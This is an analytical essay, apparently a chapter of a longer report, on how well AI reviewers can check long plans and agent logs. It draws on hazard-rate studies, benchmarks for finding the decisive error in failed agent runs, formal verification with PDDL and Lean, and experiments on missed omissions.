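In February 2026 Ord changed position in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to rise or fall during a task. The fitted rate fell for every agent, and fell faster for people. If this is right, an agent that has got through the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second hour than it was in the first. The independent formula would then underestimate an agent's chance of completing tasks much longer than its horizon.

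The Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, but their estimates differ at high reliability. The length of task that an agent completes 99% of the time is 20 times shorter on the Weibull curve than on METR's. Anyone who wants a long plan without errors faces the same difficulty, because models that give similar estimates where data is plentiful can give very different ones at the extremes.

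### Why the curve can't settle it

Ord had already noted in 2025 that mixing easy and hard tasks could make a constant failure rate look like a falling one. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for their length and half are hard. An agent's chance of success halves with every hour of task length on the hard tasks and every 16 hours on the easy ones, so its failure rate stays constant within each task. Across both kinds of task, the agent would complete 73% of one-hour tasks, 58% of two-hour tasks, 45% of four-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks.

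Someone who assumed all the tasks were alike would conclude that the agent fails 27% of the time in the first hour but only about 6% of the time in each hour between the fourth and the eighth. The rate appears to fall because almost all the successes on long tasks come from the easy ones.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved in November that this problem affects METR's curves in general. If such a curve is not too steep, a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can produce it exactly, and so can tasks whose failure rates rise during the task. Measuring the curve more precisely would therefore not show that the rate falls within a task.

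Running the same task more than once provides the missing information. In the example, two runs both succeed on 58% of one-hour tasks, and a single run completes the same share of two-hour tasks. These match because, with a constant failure rate, two one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one two-hour run. If the rate fell during a task, the second hour would be safer than the first, so two one-hour runs would both succeed as often as a single run of a task longer than two hours. If the rate rose, the matching task would be shorter than two hours.

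Zhao applied this test to METR's two public releases of data on individual runs. The main analyses gave no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. In the older release, GPT-5 succeeded in both of two runs of a one-hour task about as often as it succeeded in one run of a 74-minute task. The results for all five leading models in that release were evidence against a constant or falling rate.

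The results from the newer release were less clear. Zhao got the same result for nine of ten leading models in the main analysis, but for none of them when using only the tasks on which METR had timed people.

Agents' runs on the same task tend to have the same outcome, which is why the matching task is so short. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) also re-analysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Zhao reports that they found an agent's runs on a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Zhao's method assumes that any such agreement comes from the tasks themselves. Runs can also agree for other reasons, such as a technical fault shared by runs launched together, so Zhao also compared runs launched at different times.

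To read any of these results as a change in the failure rate during a task, we have to assume that a long task behaves like a short one continued. The first hour of a three-hour task would have to carry the same risk as an entire one-hour task. METR's data can't test this assumption, because each task has only one length. Long tasks may be harder from the start, and Zhao's results for the leading models could reflect that instead of a failure rate that rises during the task.

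Nguyen and Fithian analyzed 228 METR tasks and found that those that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI systems than those that take two minutes, which is another reason for caution about the horizontal axis. Unlike minutes, a plan's steps are not a consistent unit, so the number of steps may be an even poorer guide to difficulty than time.

### What this means for review

These studies all test models on doing tasks, not on reviewing plans. An agent that makes a mistake may be unable to finish, whereas a reviewer that misses an error at step 40 can still judge step 41 correctly. An agent's half-life therefore can't be converted into a miss rate, and a long time horizon doesn't show that a model can review long plans.

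The problem with mixtures does carry over, because we can't tell from a length curve drawn from different plans whether reviewers get worse as they read or whether some plans are harder to review throughout. Giving a reviewer the same plan several times, with no memory of its earlier attempts, would help separate these two explanations.

Researchers who study review can also test the same plan at several lengths, which can't be done with METR's data. This would show directly whether reviewing a long plan is like reviewing a short one and then continuing.

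### Evidence that errors cluster

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the independent formula on agents. The agents had to retrieve and change information held by simulated online services, both in chains of up to 20 linked subtasks and in each subtask separately. Multiplying the success rates on the separate subtasks predicted that the 19 models would complete 41% of the 20-subtask chains, but they completed 74%. For chains of two subtasks, the prediction and the result were both 84%.

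Part of the difference comes from the scoring. A chain's score depended only on its final result and the earlier subtasks that later ones needed, so an agent could skip some of the work and still pass. Wan and colleagues also suggest that agents that cope with the early part of a simulated service tend to cope with the rest.

The failures were concentrated in one type of error and in two of the nine simulated services. In 169 of the 219 failed runs, the agent did everything correctly until its final answer, which was wrong or incomplete. The two services accounted for 167 of those 169 runs. An average failure rate across all nine services would not accurately describe these two or the other seven.

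Errors also cluster within a single piece of reasoning. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, gave models puzzles that require exact bookkeeping, such as tracking the order of a list through a series of swaps, and checked each step the models wrote. The next step was wrong 3.1% of the time after a correct step and 8.9% of the time, or 2.87 times as often, after a wrong one.

What this ratio means for a long plan depends on its cause. If each error makes the next more likely, the chance of a clean plan hardly changes, because a clean plan has no first error to trigger others. In the 3,000-step plan, with the average rate of surviving errors still at 0.6%, that chance would rise only from about 1 in 70 million to 1 in 57 million.

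Alternatively, some puzzles may be harder than others. In the gamma example, no error causes another, but a surviving error is still about three times as likely after an error as after a correct step, because errors are concentrated in bad plans. The chance of a clean plan in that example was 16%, so almost the same ratio is compatible with both forecasts. Guo and colleagues interpret their result as errors spreading from step to step, but their single ratio for all the puzzles together can't rule out differences in difficulty.

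*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separated the two causes with an experiment. The researchers gave models a list of words with a number attached to each. On every turn the model saw a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the history contained, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. Because the task stayed the same, difficulty can't explain the result.

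Larger models were no less vulnerable to earlier mistakes, but models that reasoned before answering were unaffected. However, *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that reasoning models were also more likely to be wrong after earlier mistakes. Those mistakes seem to have been the models' own, so some of the pattern could arise because harder problems cause both earlier and later mistakes.

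Studies of agents have the same weakness to different degrees. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites one in which GPT-4's attempts to edit code eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Difficult code alone could produce that gap. Another study, which allowed for differences between models and tasks, found that an agent's tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual if the previous one was. Differences in difficulty are less likely to explain that result, although some of the unusual calls may have been harmless.

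These experiments show that mistakes can lead to more mistakes when a model is producing the work. Something similar could happen to a reviewer that sees its earlier verdicts while judging each new step, since wrongly accepting one step might make it more likely to accept the steps that build on it. Starting afresh on each part of the plan would remove that influence, but it would not correct a misunderstanding that the reviewer brings to every part.

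## Finding the decisive error in long agent records

The longest work that researchers have tested AI reviewers on consists of logs of AI agents that failed at a task. A log records what an agent did and saw, sometimes over hundreds of steps, and the reviewer has to name the step that caused the failure. These tests are the closest available evidence on reviewing long plans, although finding the cause of a past failure differs from checking a plan that nobody has carried out.

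### Which mistake was responsible

*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical log. A simulated passenger asked an airline's AI agent to change a booking and consider an upgrade to business class within a budget of $200. Upgrading both flights would have cost $408, so the agent offered to upgrade only the outbound one. The change failed because the airline requires the same cabin class for every flight in a booking. The agent mistook this for a payment problem, tried other ways to pay, and finally passed the passenger to a human.

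The agent made several mistakes in the 49 steps of this log. At step 9 it ignored the hours at which the passenger wanted to fly, but the next turn produced a suitable flight anyway. At step 13 it left a $30 insurance fee out of its sums. At step 25 it made the offer that broke the airline's rules, which led to the failed payments. The reviewer should name step 25 here because it is the decisive error, whereas a mathematics test such as ProcessBench would require step 9, the first wrong step.

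The decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Zhang and colleagues, who built the Who&When dataset, assume that everything after the correction also goes right. Taken literally, that assumption makes the first mistake of any kind decisive. Annotators avoid this by using their judgement. Qi and colleagues told theirs to ignore mistakes that the agent later corrected or that never affected the outcome. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, instead assume that the agents carry on after the correction as they normally would. This definition would usually exclude mistakes the agents recovered from anyway. But testing whether a mistake meets it requires running the agents again, and one changed step can alter everything that follows.

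Whether an error in an agent record was decisive depends on what would have happened without it, and annotators often disagree about that. Checking a line of algebra doesn't require this judgment, because a wrong line is wrong regardless of what comes after it.

### Accuracy on short and long logs

Who&When contains 184 failure logs, which three experts annotated in about 84 hours. In the original 2025 tests, the best method identified the decisive step in only 14.2% of the logs.

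Qi and colleagues tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on Who&When and a second collection of logs. Average accuracy fell as the logs got longer. In a larger comparison that added customer-service and software logs, existing methods identified the decisive step in 35% to 50% of the shortest logs and in fewer than 15% of the longest.

Sorting the results by dataset gives a less tidy picture. The last column averages the published scores of the seven models.

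| Logs | Average steps | Exact-step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically designed agents | 9 | 40% |
| GAIA, research questions | 29 | 30% |
| τ²-Bench, customer service | 29 | 46% |
| Who&When, hand-built agents | 52 | 18% |
| WebShop, online shopping | 52 | 22% |
| ALFWorld, simulated household tasks | 60 | 13% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software | 120 | 14% |

Models did worse on all four datasets that average more than 50 steps than on the three shorter ones. But the customer-service logs were easier to diagnose than the shortest logs, despite being three times as long. The research logs are as long as the customer-service logs, yet accuracy on them was 16 percentage points lower. The software logs are twice as long as the household logs and were no harder to diagnose. Accuracy clearly depends a great deal on the kind of task, so a curve of accuracy against length that pools these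 datasets will partly reflect which tasks produce long logs.

The seven models may also not have seen some evidence, because the prompts truncated the text of long logs. Qi and colleagues' system, TrajDebug, keeps nearby steps in detail and summarises distant ones. When they replaced the summaries with the same truncation, its accuracy fell from 53% to 20% on customer service and from 24% to 15% on software. Some of the decline with length could therefore come from how researchers present long logs to the reviewer.

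### Most mistakes weren't decisive

Qi and colleagues also had three annotators look for every error in 50 failed logs, counting an error only if all three had marked it independently. They found 381 errors in 1,373 steps, so more than a quarter of the steps were wrong. The average log had 7.6 errors, of which one was decisive.

Of the 331 errors that weren't decisive, the agents later repaired 205 (61.9%). Another 104 (31.4%) persisted to the end of the run, and the remaining 22 (6.6%) stayed in place but did no harm. In one case, an agent counted four search results as two, and nothing it did later depended on the number.

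Longer logs contained more errors, which makes the decisive one harder to pick out, even for a reviewer that finds them all. A reviewer that found all eight errors in a log but couldn't tell which was decisive would name the right one only 12.5% of the time. Low exact-step accuracy on long logs is therefore weak evidence that reviewers miss many errors.

The decisive error may also look less serious than its consequences. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this "downstream contamination". An agent that clicks the wrong link can then make a series of failed attempts to recover, each of which looks worse than the click. Their method scores how suspicious each step looks, then adds part of that score to the earlier steps it depended on. With one model, this raised accuracy from 39% to 48% on the shorter half of Who&When,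 but only from 33% to 34% on the longer half.

TrajDebug follows each error through the log. It first looks for steps that conflict with an instruction, an earlier result or the agent's own reasoning, and must quote both sides. It then checks whether the agent corrected the error and whether the error had a lasting effect, and chooses the decisive one mainly from those that still mattered. This raised the underlying model's average accuracy across the seven datasets from 26% to 34%. On the software logs, TrajDebug without the check for repairs did no better than the model alone, although with only 86 logs the whole difference is about seven cases.

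### Longer logs in LongRCA

LongRCA contains 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps and a maximum of 728. In more than a quarter of them, over 100 steps follow the decisive error. Zhang and colleagues (not the team behind Who&When) compared six methods, all using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Reading the whole log at once identified the decisive step in 7.6% of cases. The best existing method, ECHO, which combines several analyses by vote, did so in 13.2%.

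The team's own method, RCTA, reached 24.1%. It summarises the log in segments, uses the summaries to choose suspicious steps, and then reads the original text of those steps. It also retrieves the instructions one agent gave another, to judge whether an error was already in the instruction or arose when the second agent carried it out.

| Steps in the log | Logs | Whole log at once | ECHO | RCTA |
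|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–63 | 290 | 21.4% | 27.9% | 34.8% |
| 64–129 | 211 | 6.2% | 11.4% | 18.5% |
| 130–172 | 212 | 2.8% | 7.1% | 21.2% |
| 173–220 | 215 | 0.9% | 7.9% | 18.6% |
| 221–728 | 212 | 1.9% | 6.1% | 23.6% |

All six methods did worse in every longer group than in the shortest one, but they didn't decline steadily after that. RCTA did better on the longest logs than on those of 64 to 129 steps, whereas a straight line through its first two scores would have reached zero accuracy at about 165 steps. Reading the whole log at once also levelled off, but only because its accuracy was already close to zero.

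These groups differ in their tasks as well as their lengths. The web and customer-service logs average fewer than 60 steps, so they probably make up most of the shortest group. RCTA identified the decisive step in 38% of the software logs, which average 287 steps, but in 19% of the travel-planning logs, which average 166. The software logs may well explain why RCTA improved in the longest group.

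RCTA's success on software is probably due in part to the written instructions in those logs, which one agent gives another after diagnosing the fault. Zhang and colleagues studied 80 software and terminal logs with such instructions, and in 41 of them the decisive error was in an instruction. Withholding the instructions lowered RCTA's accuracy on those 41 logs by 27 percentage points but did not change its accuracy on the other 39. The length of a log may matter less when it is easy to trace what each step was based on.

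Comparing logs from the same source removes some of the differences between tasks. In these comparisons, the number of steps between the decisive error and the end of the log had no consistent effect on accuracy. As that distance grew, RCTA's accuracy rose from 16% to 21% on travel planning and fell from 47% to 17% on web tasks. On the service tasks from VitaBench, all six methods did best at middle distances.

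The amount of text had a somewhat clearer effect. On travel planning and VitaBench, every method was less accurate on the logs with the most text than on those with the least. Results for software and web tasks varied between methods. If text matters more than the number of steps, a long plan may be closer to the tested logs than its step count suggests. The average LongRCA log has about 182,000 characters, about as many as a plan of 3,000 steps with 60 characters each. But steps that short would omit a lot of detail, which could make them harder to judge.

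Xia and colleagues checked whether log length affected accuracy within each half of Who&When. In the half with short logs, their method identified the decisive step in 36%, 30%, 40% and 45% of logs across four groups of increasing length. Accuracy showed no overall decline, but these logs have at most ten steps, so the result is only weak evidence about long ones.

On the other half of Who&When, where logs run to 130 steps, accuracy fell from 50% in the group with the shortest logs to 17% in the next group and zero in the two longest. These percentages imply about six logs per group, which would mean four successes among the 12 shorter logs and none among the 12 longer ones. If length made no difference, all four successes would fall in the same set of 12 about 9% of the time.

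### Making the same task longer

A better comparison would use shorter and longer versions of the same task, rather than short tasks and different, longer ones. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks for the HORIZON benchmark by either inserting steps that the agent couldn't skip or combining several independent tasks into one. Agents using GPT-5 and Claude 4 models handled small extensions fairly well but failed much more often as tasks grew longer. The length at which performance dropped differed among web, operating-system, database and robot tasks. Some of the drop would happen even if no part of the task became harder, because a longer task has more parts that can fail.

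HORIZON measures how often agents succeed, so it can't show whether reviewers get worse as logs get longer. An AI judge read the failed logs, but it classified the type of failure instead of locating the decisive step. Wang and colleagues compared its labels with a person's on only 40 logs.

Their way of building tasks could still improve tests of review. Researchers could collect failed runs of the same task at several lengths, have experts mark the decisive error in each, and check whether reviewers find it less often in longer runs. The researchers would need to choose the runs carefully. Agents seldom fail the shortest versions, so the few failures at that length may be unusual, and longer runs will tend to contain more errors of every kind.

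### Reviewing before and after execution

Every log in Who&When, LongRCA, and Qi and colleagues' tests comes from a failed run, and the reviewer has to name a step. It can pick the most suspicious step without deciding whether that step is bad enough to reject. Someone reviewing a plan doesn't know whether it contains a serious error, and may have to find several. Tests that use only failed runs can't measure how often a reviewer would reject a sound run. Rahman and colleagues could detect GPT-5.5's many false alarms only because their tests included successful runs.

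Some tests also tell the reviewer the correct answer to the agent's task, which helps some methods and not others. In Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' tests on a large set of question-answering logs, having the answer raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 44% to 59% when it went through the log step by step, but lowered it from 28% to 25% when it read the whole log at once.

Logs also contain feedback, such as error messages and test results. An action that looked reasonable may turn out to be wrong 50 steps later. Zhang and colleagues warn that a decisive error in LongRCA may not be recognisable when it occurs, and they didn't test reviewers on logs that stop at that point. A plan has no such feedback, but it also has no failed retries to distract the reviewer from the original mistake.

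Qi and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how many decisive errors a reviewer might catch in advance. In their customer-service logs, 52% of these errors conflicted with the task's instructions, as the airline agent's offer did, and 46% conflicted with something earlier in the log. In the software logs, 73% conflicted with the instructions and 24% with something earlier. Errors that break an instruction could be visible in a written plan. Many of the others depend on what the agent discovered along the way, which the planner may not yet know. Reviewers may find even the instruction-breaking errors harder to spot than the annotators did, since the annotators knew how each run had failed.

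A review can be useful without naming the exact step. Qi and colleagues turned diagnoses of failed runs into advice and had the agent try the same tasks again. Advice from a simple prompt raised the average success rate from 78% to 87%, and advice from TrajDebug raised it to 89%. Some of both gains may come from having a second attempt. When the agent used advice from past failures on new tasks, the simple prompt added 0.3 percentage points and TrajDebug added 5.7. A vague diagnosis may be enough to help the agent succeed on a retry, but a more accurate one seems to help more on new tasks.

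### Plans that succeed despite their errors

The chance that a plan has no errors can be far lower than the chance that it succeeds, because people and agents can repair errors as they go. Qi and colleagues' 50 logs contain 381 errors, counting the decisive ones, and about 60% of these were either repaired or harmless. If the same is true of the 3,000-step plan from the earlier example, which still has 18 errors on average after review, about seven of those errors would matter. If every step carries the same risk, the chance that the plan has no errors that matter is about 1 in 1,500, compared with a 1 in 70 million chance that it has no errors at all.

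That is a very large improvement, but it is still far from enough. For a 90% chance of success, about 169 of every 170 remaining errors would have to be repaired or harmless.

The 60% figure comes only from failed runs, so it probably understates how often agents recover. Successful runs can also contain many non-fatal mistakes. But these agents were mostly searching, shopping or answering questions, where trying again is easy. Repairs may be much less common in projects that involve pouring concrete or signing contracts. Some steps in software work cannot be undone either. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes a database's backup before it has finished moving the data.

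The order of the steps can determine whether a mistake is repairable. In the server plan, step 7 is to erase the old server and step 8 is to ask the staff to check their files. If the two steps were swapped, the staff would notice that their personal folders were missing while the old server still held them, and someone could copy them across. Step 4 would still be wrong, but the repair would take an afternoon and no files would be lost. A reviewer that can't find every error in 3,000 steps could still prevent much of the damage by finding the irreversible steps and making sure that someone checks the earlier work before they are carried out.

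## What makes a step in a plan checkable

A reviewer can judge a line of algebra from the line above it and the rules of algebra, but judging a plan step such as "pour the foundations in week 9" requires knowing about the soil, the weather, the concrete order and the crew. The reviewer may also have to wait months to learn whether the step was a mistake. Yet the fourth premise is that a step in a plan is as checkable as a step in mathematics.

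Whether a reviewer can check a step depends on at least five things: whether a written standard of correctness exists, whether the reviewer knows the situation before the step, how much earlier text the reviewer needs to judge it, how soon feedback arrives, and whether experts agree.

| | From 2x + 6 = 10, conclude x = 2 | Make a booking form reject past dates | Pour the foundations in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
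| Written standard | Rules of algebra | Specification and tests, often incomplete | Building code for the concrete, none for the timing |
| State before the step | The line above | The current program, which the reviewer can open | A forecast of ground, weather and deliveries |
| Earlier text needed | One line | The form and whatever uses it | Soil survey, drawings, orders and crew schedule |
| Speed of feedback | Seconds | Minutes, if tests exist | Weeks or months |
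| Expert agreement | Almost complete | High on faults, lower on design | Often partial |

How checkable a step is depends on more than its field. "Pay the steel supplier $40,000" belongs to a building plan, but anyone with the invoice can check it in a minute. "Make the booking form friendlier" is a code change, yet it gives reviewers no standard to check it against. A planner can therefore make some steps easier to review by rewording them.

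### Plans that a program can check

Some plans are completely checkable, such as those that planning researchers write in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL description lists the facts that hold at the start, the goal, and each type of action's preconditions (facts that must hold before the action) and effects (facts that the action makes true or false). A program called VAL then goes through the plan from the starting facts, testing each action's preconditions and updating the facts, and finally tests the goal. VAL can also report why a plan fails, for instance because an action's preconditions don't hold or because the plan never reaches the goal. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (Belcamino, Attolino et al., 2026) used VAL to score plans written by a language model.

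In a PDDL version of the server plan, erasing the old server could have the precondition that the staff have confirmed their files. VAL would then report at step 7 that nobody had confirmed anything. It would detect the mistake in step 4 at the end of the plan if the goal required the personal folders to be on the new server. If the person who wrote the goal had also forgotten those folders, VAL would accept a reordered plan that still destroyed them.

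VAL makes the same comparison at step 3,000 as at step 3. A longer plan takes more computing time, but VAL's miss rate and false alarm rate, measured against the PDDL description, are both zero, so the clean-plan probability doesn't fall with length. This is compatible with the limit of 5 to 30 actions for verified agent systems, because many of those systems have to reason about everything an agent might do, while VAL only follows one fixed plan from one known starting point.

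The weak point is the description, because VAL takes the effects of each action as given. If copying always works in the description, VAL will accept a plan with no remedy for a failed copy. Language models are also unreliable at writing these descriptions. On one benchmark covered by *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, only 24.8% to 34.2% of their translations from ordinary language into PDDL kept the original meaning. Many of the faulty translations were still valid PDDL, so a checker would run on them and give false assurance.

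### Checking what the statement means

Mathematicians similarly use proof checkers such as Lean, a programming language in which they write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. Lean's core program, the kernel, checks whether each proof establishes its theorem. If the proof passes, nobody has to read it to know that the theorem holds, as *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains.

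A longer proof again takes more time to check, but the check is no less reliable. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), Claude completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem of about fourteen million lines in eleven days. That is more than 4,000 lines for every step of a 3,000-step plan, yet Lean's kernel is no more likely to accept an error in the last line than in the first.

People still have to check whether the theorem means what its authors intended. *Quantum Cryptography and Autoformalization in Lean* (2026) reports errors caught by reviewing the statements, hypotheses and definitions without rechecking the proofs. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve* (2026) explains that a theorem can pass the kernel and still mislead if it proves something weaker than intended or rests on a hypothesis that nothing satisfies. For example, "Every even prime above 10 is a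 perfect square" is true because there are no such primes, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

In November 2026, five outside physicists reviewed an OpenAI model's proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically well defined. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they checked that about a million lines of Lean corresponded to the problem and said they were satisfied. The model had also written a 1,147-page proof in ordinary language, which the physicists said they "do not claim to fully understand".

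They could accept the proof without following it because Lean had already checked the steps. Peter Woit, a Columbia University mathematician and critic of the announcement, likewise notes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the physicists' assessments mainly compare the Lean code with the claims stated in words.

In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit mainly objects that OpenAI proved only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem excludes unless the solver also establishes certain properties of the resulting theory. Lean can't settle this disagreement, because someone can accept every line of the proof and still deny that the statement it proves answers the prize question.

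Even specialists find it hard to write a formal statement that matches the intended problem. The maintainers of the public library *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* warn that a two-dimensional toy model could satisfy its version of the Yang–Mills problem. Until September 2026, one of the library's axioms was self-contradictory, so no theory could have met the definition.

A formal proof can also differ from the document that people read. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof for another prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen found the paper and the proof don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, so the mathematical result is probably correct. The same mismatch in a building plan could be dangerous, because the builders would follow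 the document and not the code.

Exact checking can also be slow once translation time is included. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* cites OpenAI's statement that its models had a Yang–Mills proof in ordinary language on 9 September 2026 and finished the Lean version on 16 October. The formal check was ready more than five weeks after the proof, even with some of the most capable models doing the work.

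If someone could put a 3,000-step factory plan into PDDL, people could review the PDDL description instead of the steps. This would save a lot of work if the description were short, but a factory plan may contain hundreds of types of action, each with its own preconditions and effects, and few of them would come from an existing library. Testing whether VAL rejects plans that experts know to be bad would partly guard against errors in the description. The quantum cryptography team's AI agents did something comparable when they searched for counterexamples to a statement before trying to prove it.

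### What a model can learn from short plans

Most real plans will never be written in PDDL, so language models will have to review them directly. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du et al., 2026) studies when a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, can learn to check long plans after training only on short ones. It proves that this depends on how the plan's actions affect the facts.

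One of the puzzles involves putting coloured balls into bags. Under strict rules, a plan may add a colour to a bag only if the bag lacks it, and remove a colour only if the bag has it. Suppose a bag starts empty and the red steps are *add, remove, add*. Counting +1 for each addition and −1 for each removal gives 1, then 0, then 1, so the bag ends up containing red. If the count ever reached 2 or fell to −1, a step would have broken the rules. The reviewer only has to keep this count, however many other steps come in between.

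Under looser rules, adding a colour that is already in the bag or removing one that isn't has no effect. The sequences *add, add, remove* and *remove, add, add* both contain two additions of red and one removal, but only the second leaves red in the bag. The reviewer therefore can't rely on a tally and has to find the last step that affected red.

A transformer can keep a tally by spreading its attention evenly over the text. Sarrof and colleagues proved that transformers can learn to check longer plans than they trained on if every effect of an action changes something, as under the strict rules, or if actions never make a fact false. They also proved that this fails for some plans in which a fact depends on the last action that changed it. The positive result covers plans up to twice the training length, provided the training plans are long enough, but it doesn't specify how long.

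To test the theory, they trained small models on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of up to 200. Half of the plans were valid, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the results for the coloured-ball puzzles, where "objects" are the colours and bags. All of these puzzles have more objects than those in training.

| Objects | Actions in the plan | Accuracy, strict rules | Accuracy, looser rules |
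|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 100 | 100.0% | 80.2% |
| 14 | 100 | 100.0% | 71.7% |
| 15 | 100 | 99.5% | 66.6% |
| 15 | 141–160 | 99.9% | 67.1% |
| 15 | 161–180 | 99.8% | 67.0% |
| 15 | 181–200 | 99.3% | 63.5% |

The models trained on the strict rules stayed almost perfect, as the theorem predicts. Those trained on the looser rules did much worse, and longer plans accounted for only a small part of the drop. Going from 13 objects to 15 at the same plan length lowered their scores by nearly 14 percentage points, while going from 100 actions to almost 200 lowered them by only about three. For a real plan, the number of things a reviewer has to track may matter more than the number of steps.

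The models did no better than guessing on a still harder puzzle, Lights Out, even when the plans were as short as those in their training. Pressing a light in this puzzle switches it and its neighbours from on to off or from off to on, and the goal is to turn every light off. Whether a light ends up on depends on whether it was switched an odd or even number of times, so overlooking a single press reverses the answer.

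Sarrof and colleagues then rewrote the game so that each action specified the state of the affected lights before the press. This required 512 types of action, but the models now checked plans almost perfectly at every length tested. The rewrite left the puzzle unchanged but made each step's assumptions explicit, which is one of the five parts of checkability.

A planner could do something similar in ordinary language. "Open the valve, which has been closed since step 212" is easier to check than "switch the valve", because the reviewer can compare the claim with step 212. The extra text may also reveal a planner's mistake about the state of the project.

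The experiments used small models that answered without first reasoning in writing. Current frontier models can reason at length and write programs to keep track of facts, so the failures don't predict how well these models would do. The favourable cases are common among artificial puzzles, and seven of ten domains from a 2023 planning competition met the strict condition. Real projects are less likely to meet this condition because two people may order the same steel or inspect the same wall, and such redundant steps make a simple tally fail.

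### When experts disagree about the error

With many real tasks, even people who study the whole record disagree about what went wrong. Qi and colleagues had three annotators mark the decisive error in each log and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Kappa was 0.91 for the customer-service logs and 0.67 for the coding logs, which are about four times as long. A majority of annotators agreed on a usable answer for 98% of the customer-service logs and 92% of the coding logs.

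Agreement in LongRCA was much lower. Zhang and colleagues compared 310 pairs of annotations, and the two annotators had chosen the same step in 40.3% of them. Two people picking steps at random from an average log would agree less than 1% of the time, so the observed agreement corresponds very roughly to a kappa of 0.4.

Most of the disagreements were between steps that weren't next to each other. In 38.1% of all pairs, the two choices were more than 20 steps apart. The annotators often blamed different agents. They chose the same step 59% of the time when they blamed the same agent, but only 4% when they blamed different ones. A typical annotation took 30 to 40 minutes, or about 13 seconds per step for a log of average length, so some of the disagreement may come from haste.

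Because annotators often disagreed with each other, AI reviewers' scores on LongRCA should be compared with human agreement rather than with a perfect score. A reviewer that matched the official labels as often as one annotator matched another would score about 40%, and the best method scored 24%. The ranking of methods seems reliable, because the same method came first in all 10,000 trials in which Zhang and colleagues scored against individual annotators' choices.

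It isn't clear how much of the disagreement comes from length. The coding logs are longer, but code also takes more expertise to follow. Reviewers of a plan might agree more often than these annotators did, because deciding whether one step is wrong is easier than choosing the decisive error among several mistakes. But they might also agree less often, because the annotators knew that every run had failed and could read what happened next, while two engineers who disagree about week 9 of a plan have no such record.

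Mathematics has this problem too, because the ProcessBench annotators often disagreed about olympiad solutions. In principle, they could settle a dispute by expanding the argument into steps that a program like Lean can check. Engineers who disagree about a construction schedule can also add detail, but some of the facts they need depend on events that haven't happened yet.

### A nightly price taken for a total

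One LongRCA log shows how several parts of checkability can fail at once. A user asked a team of AI agents to plan a three-day trip for one person from Plattsburgh to Fort Lauderdale on a $1,200 budget. At step 72 the accommodation agent received a list of properties whose prices weren't labelled as per night or for the whole stay. The agent assumed each price covered two nights, and at step 74 it recorded the flat that the team eventually chose as "$317 for 2 nights".

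TravelPlanner, the benchmark that supplied the task, defines these prices as nightly rates. The costs should therefore have been:

| Item | As the agents understood it | Under TravelPlanner's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flights, $341 + $255 | $596 | $596 |
| Two nights' accommodation | $317 | $634 |
| Total before food and local transport | $913 | $1,230 |

The plan was $30 over budget before any food costs were included. Several later checks missed this. The agents compared the candidate properties using the wrong totals, and the planner divided the apparent surplus between food and activities. A verifying agent approved the budget and checked the accommodation again after the flights changed, but read the price the same way both times. Near the end, the manager corrected the food and activities budget from $357 to $257 but left the $317 unchanged.

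The manager could correct the food budget by redoing a sum, because the plan contained every number needed. Spotting the accommodation error required a pricing rule that wasn't in the search results, so a reviewer could have reread all 223 steps with perfect attention and still accepted the plan. The final itinerary also listed the flat without a price, which made review harder.

The annotators marked step 73 as the decisive error because the agent first misread a price there, although it was the price of a property the team never booked. A reviewer that named step 74, where the agent misread the price of the chosen flat, would score zero.

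### Missing steps

In the tests discussed so far, the reviewer mostly looks for a wrong step, but a plan can also fail because a step is missing. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant*, compared how well people notice different faults. They took AI-written explanations of moral judgements about everyday scenes and edited some to remove an important step, add a contradiction or insert an invented detail. Each of 800 participants read one explanation and said whether it contained an error.

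Participants flagged 69% of the explanations with contradictions and 66% of those with invented details, but only 39% of those with missing steps. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound explanations. Readers can spot a contradiction by comparing two sentences, but to notice an omission they need some idea of what the text should contain. Some participants may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to state.

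AI reviewers also had difficulty finding omissions. When Park and colleagues ran a model five times on each of a set of explanations, it identified the contradictions every time but the omissions in 28% of runs. It missed 58% of the omissions in all five runs, so repeating the review did not find them.

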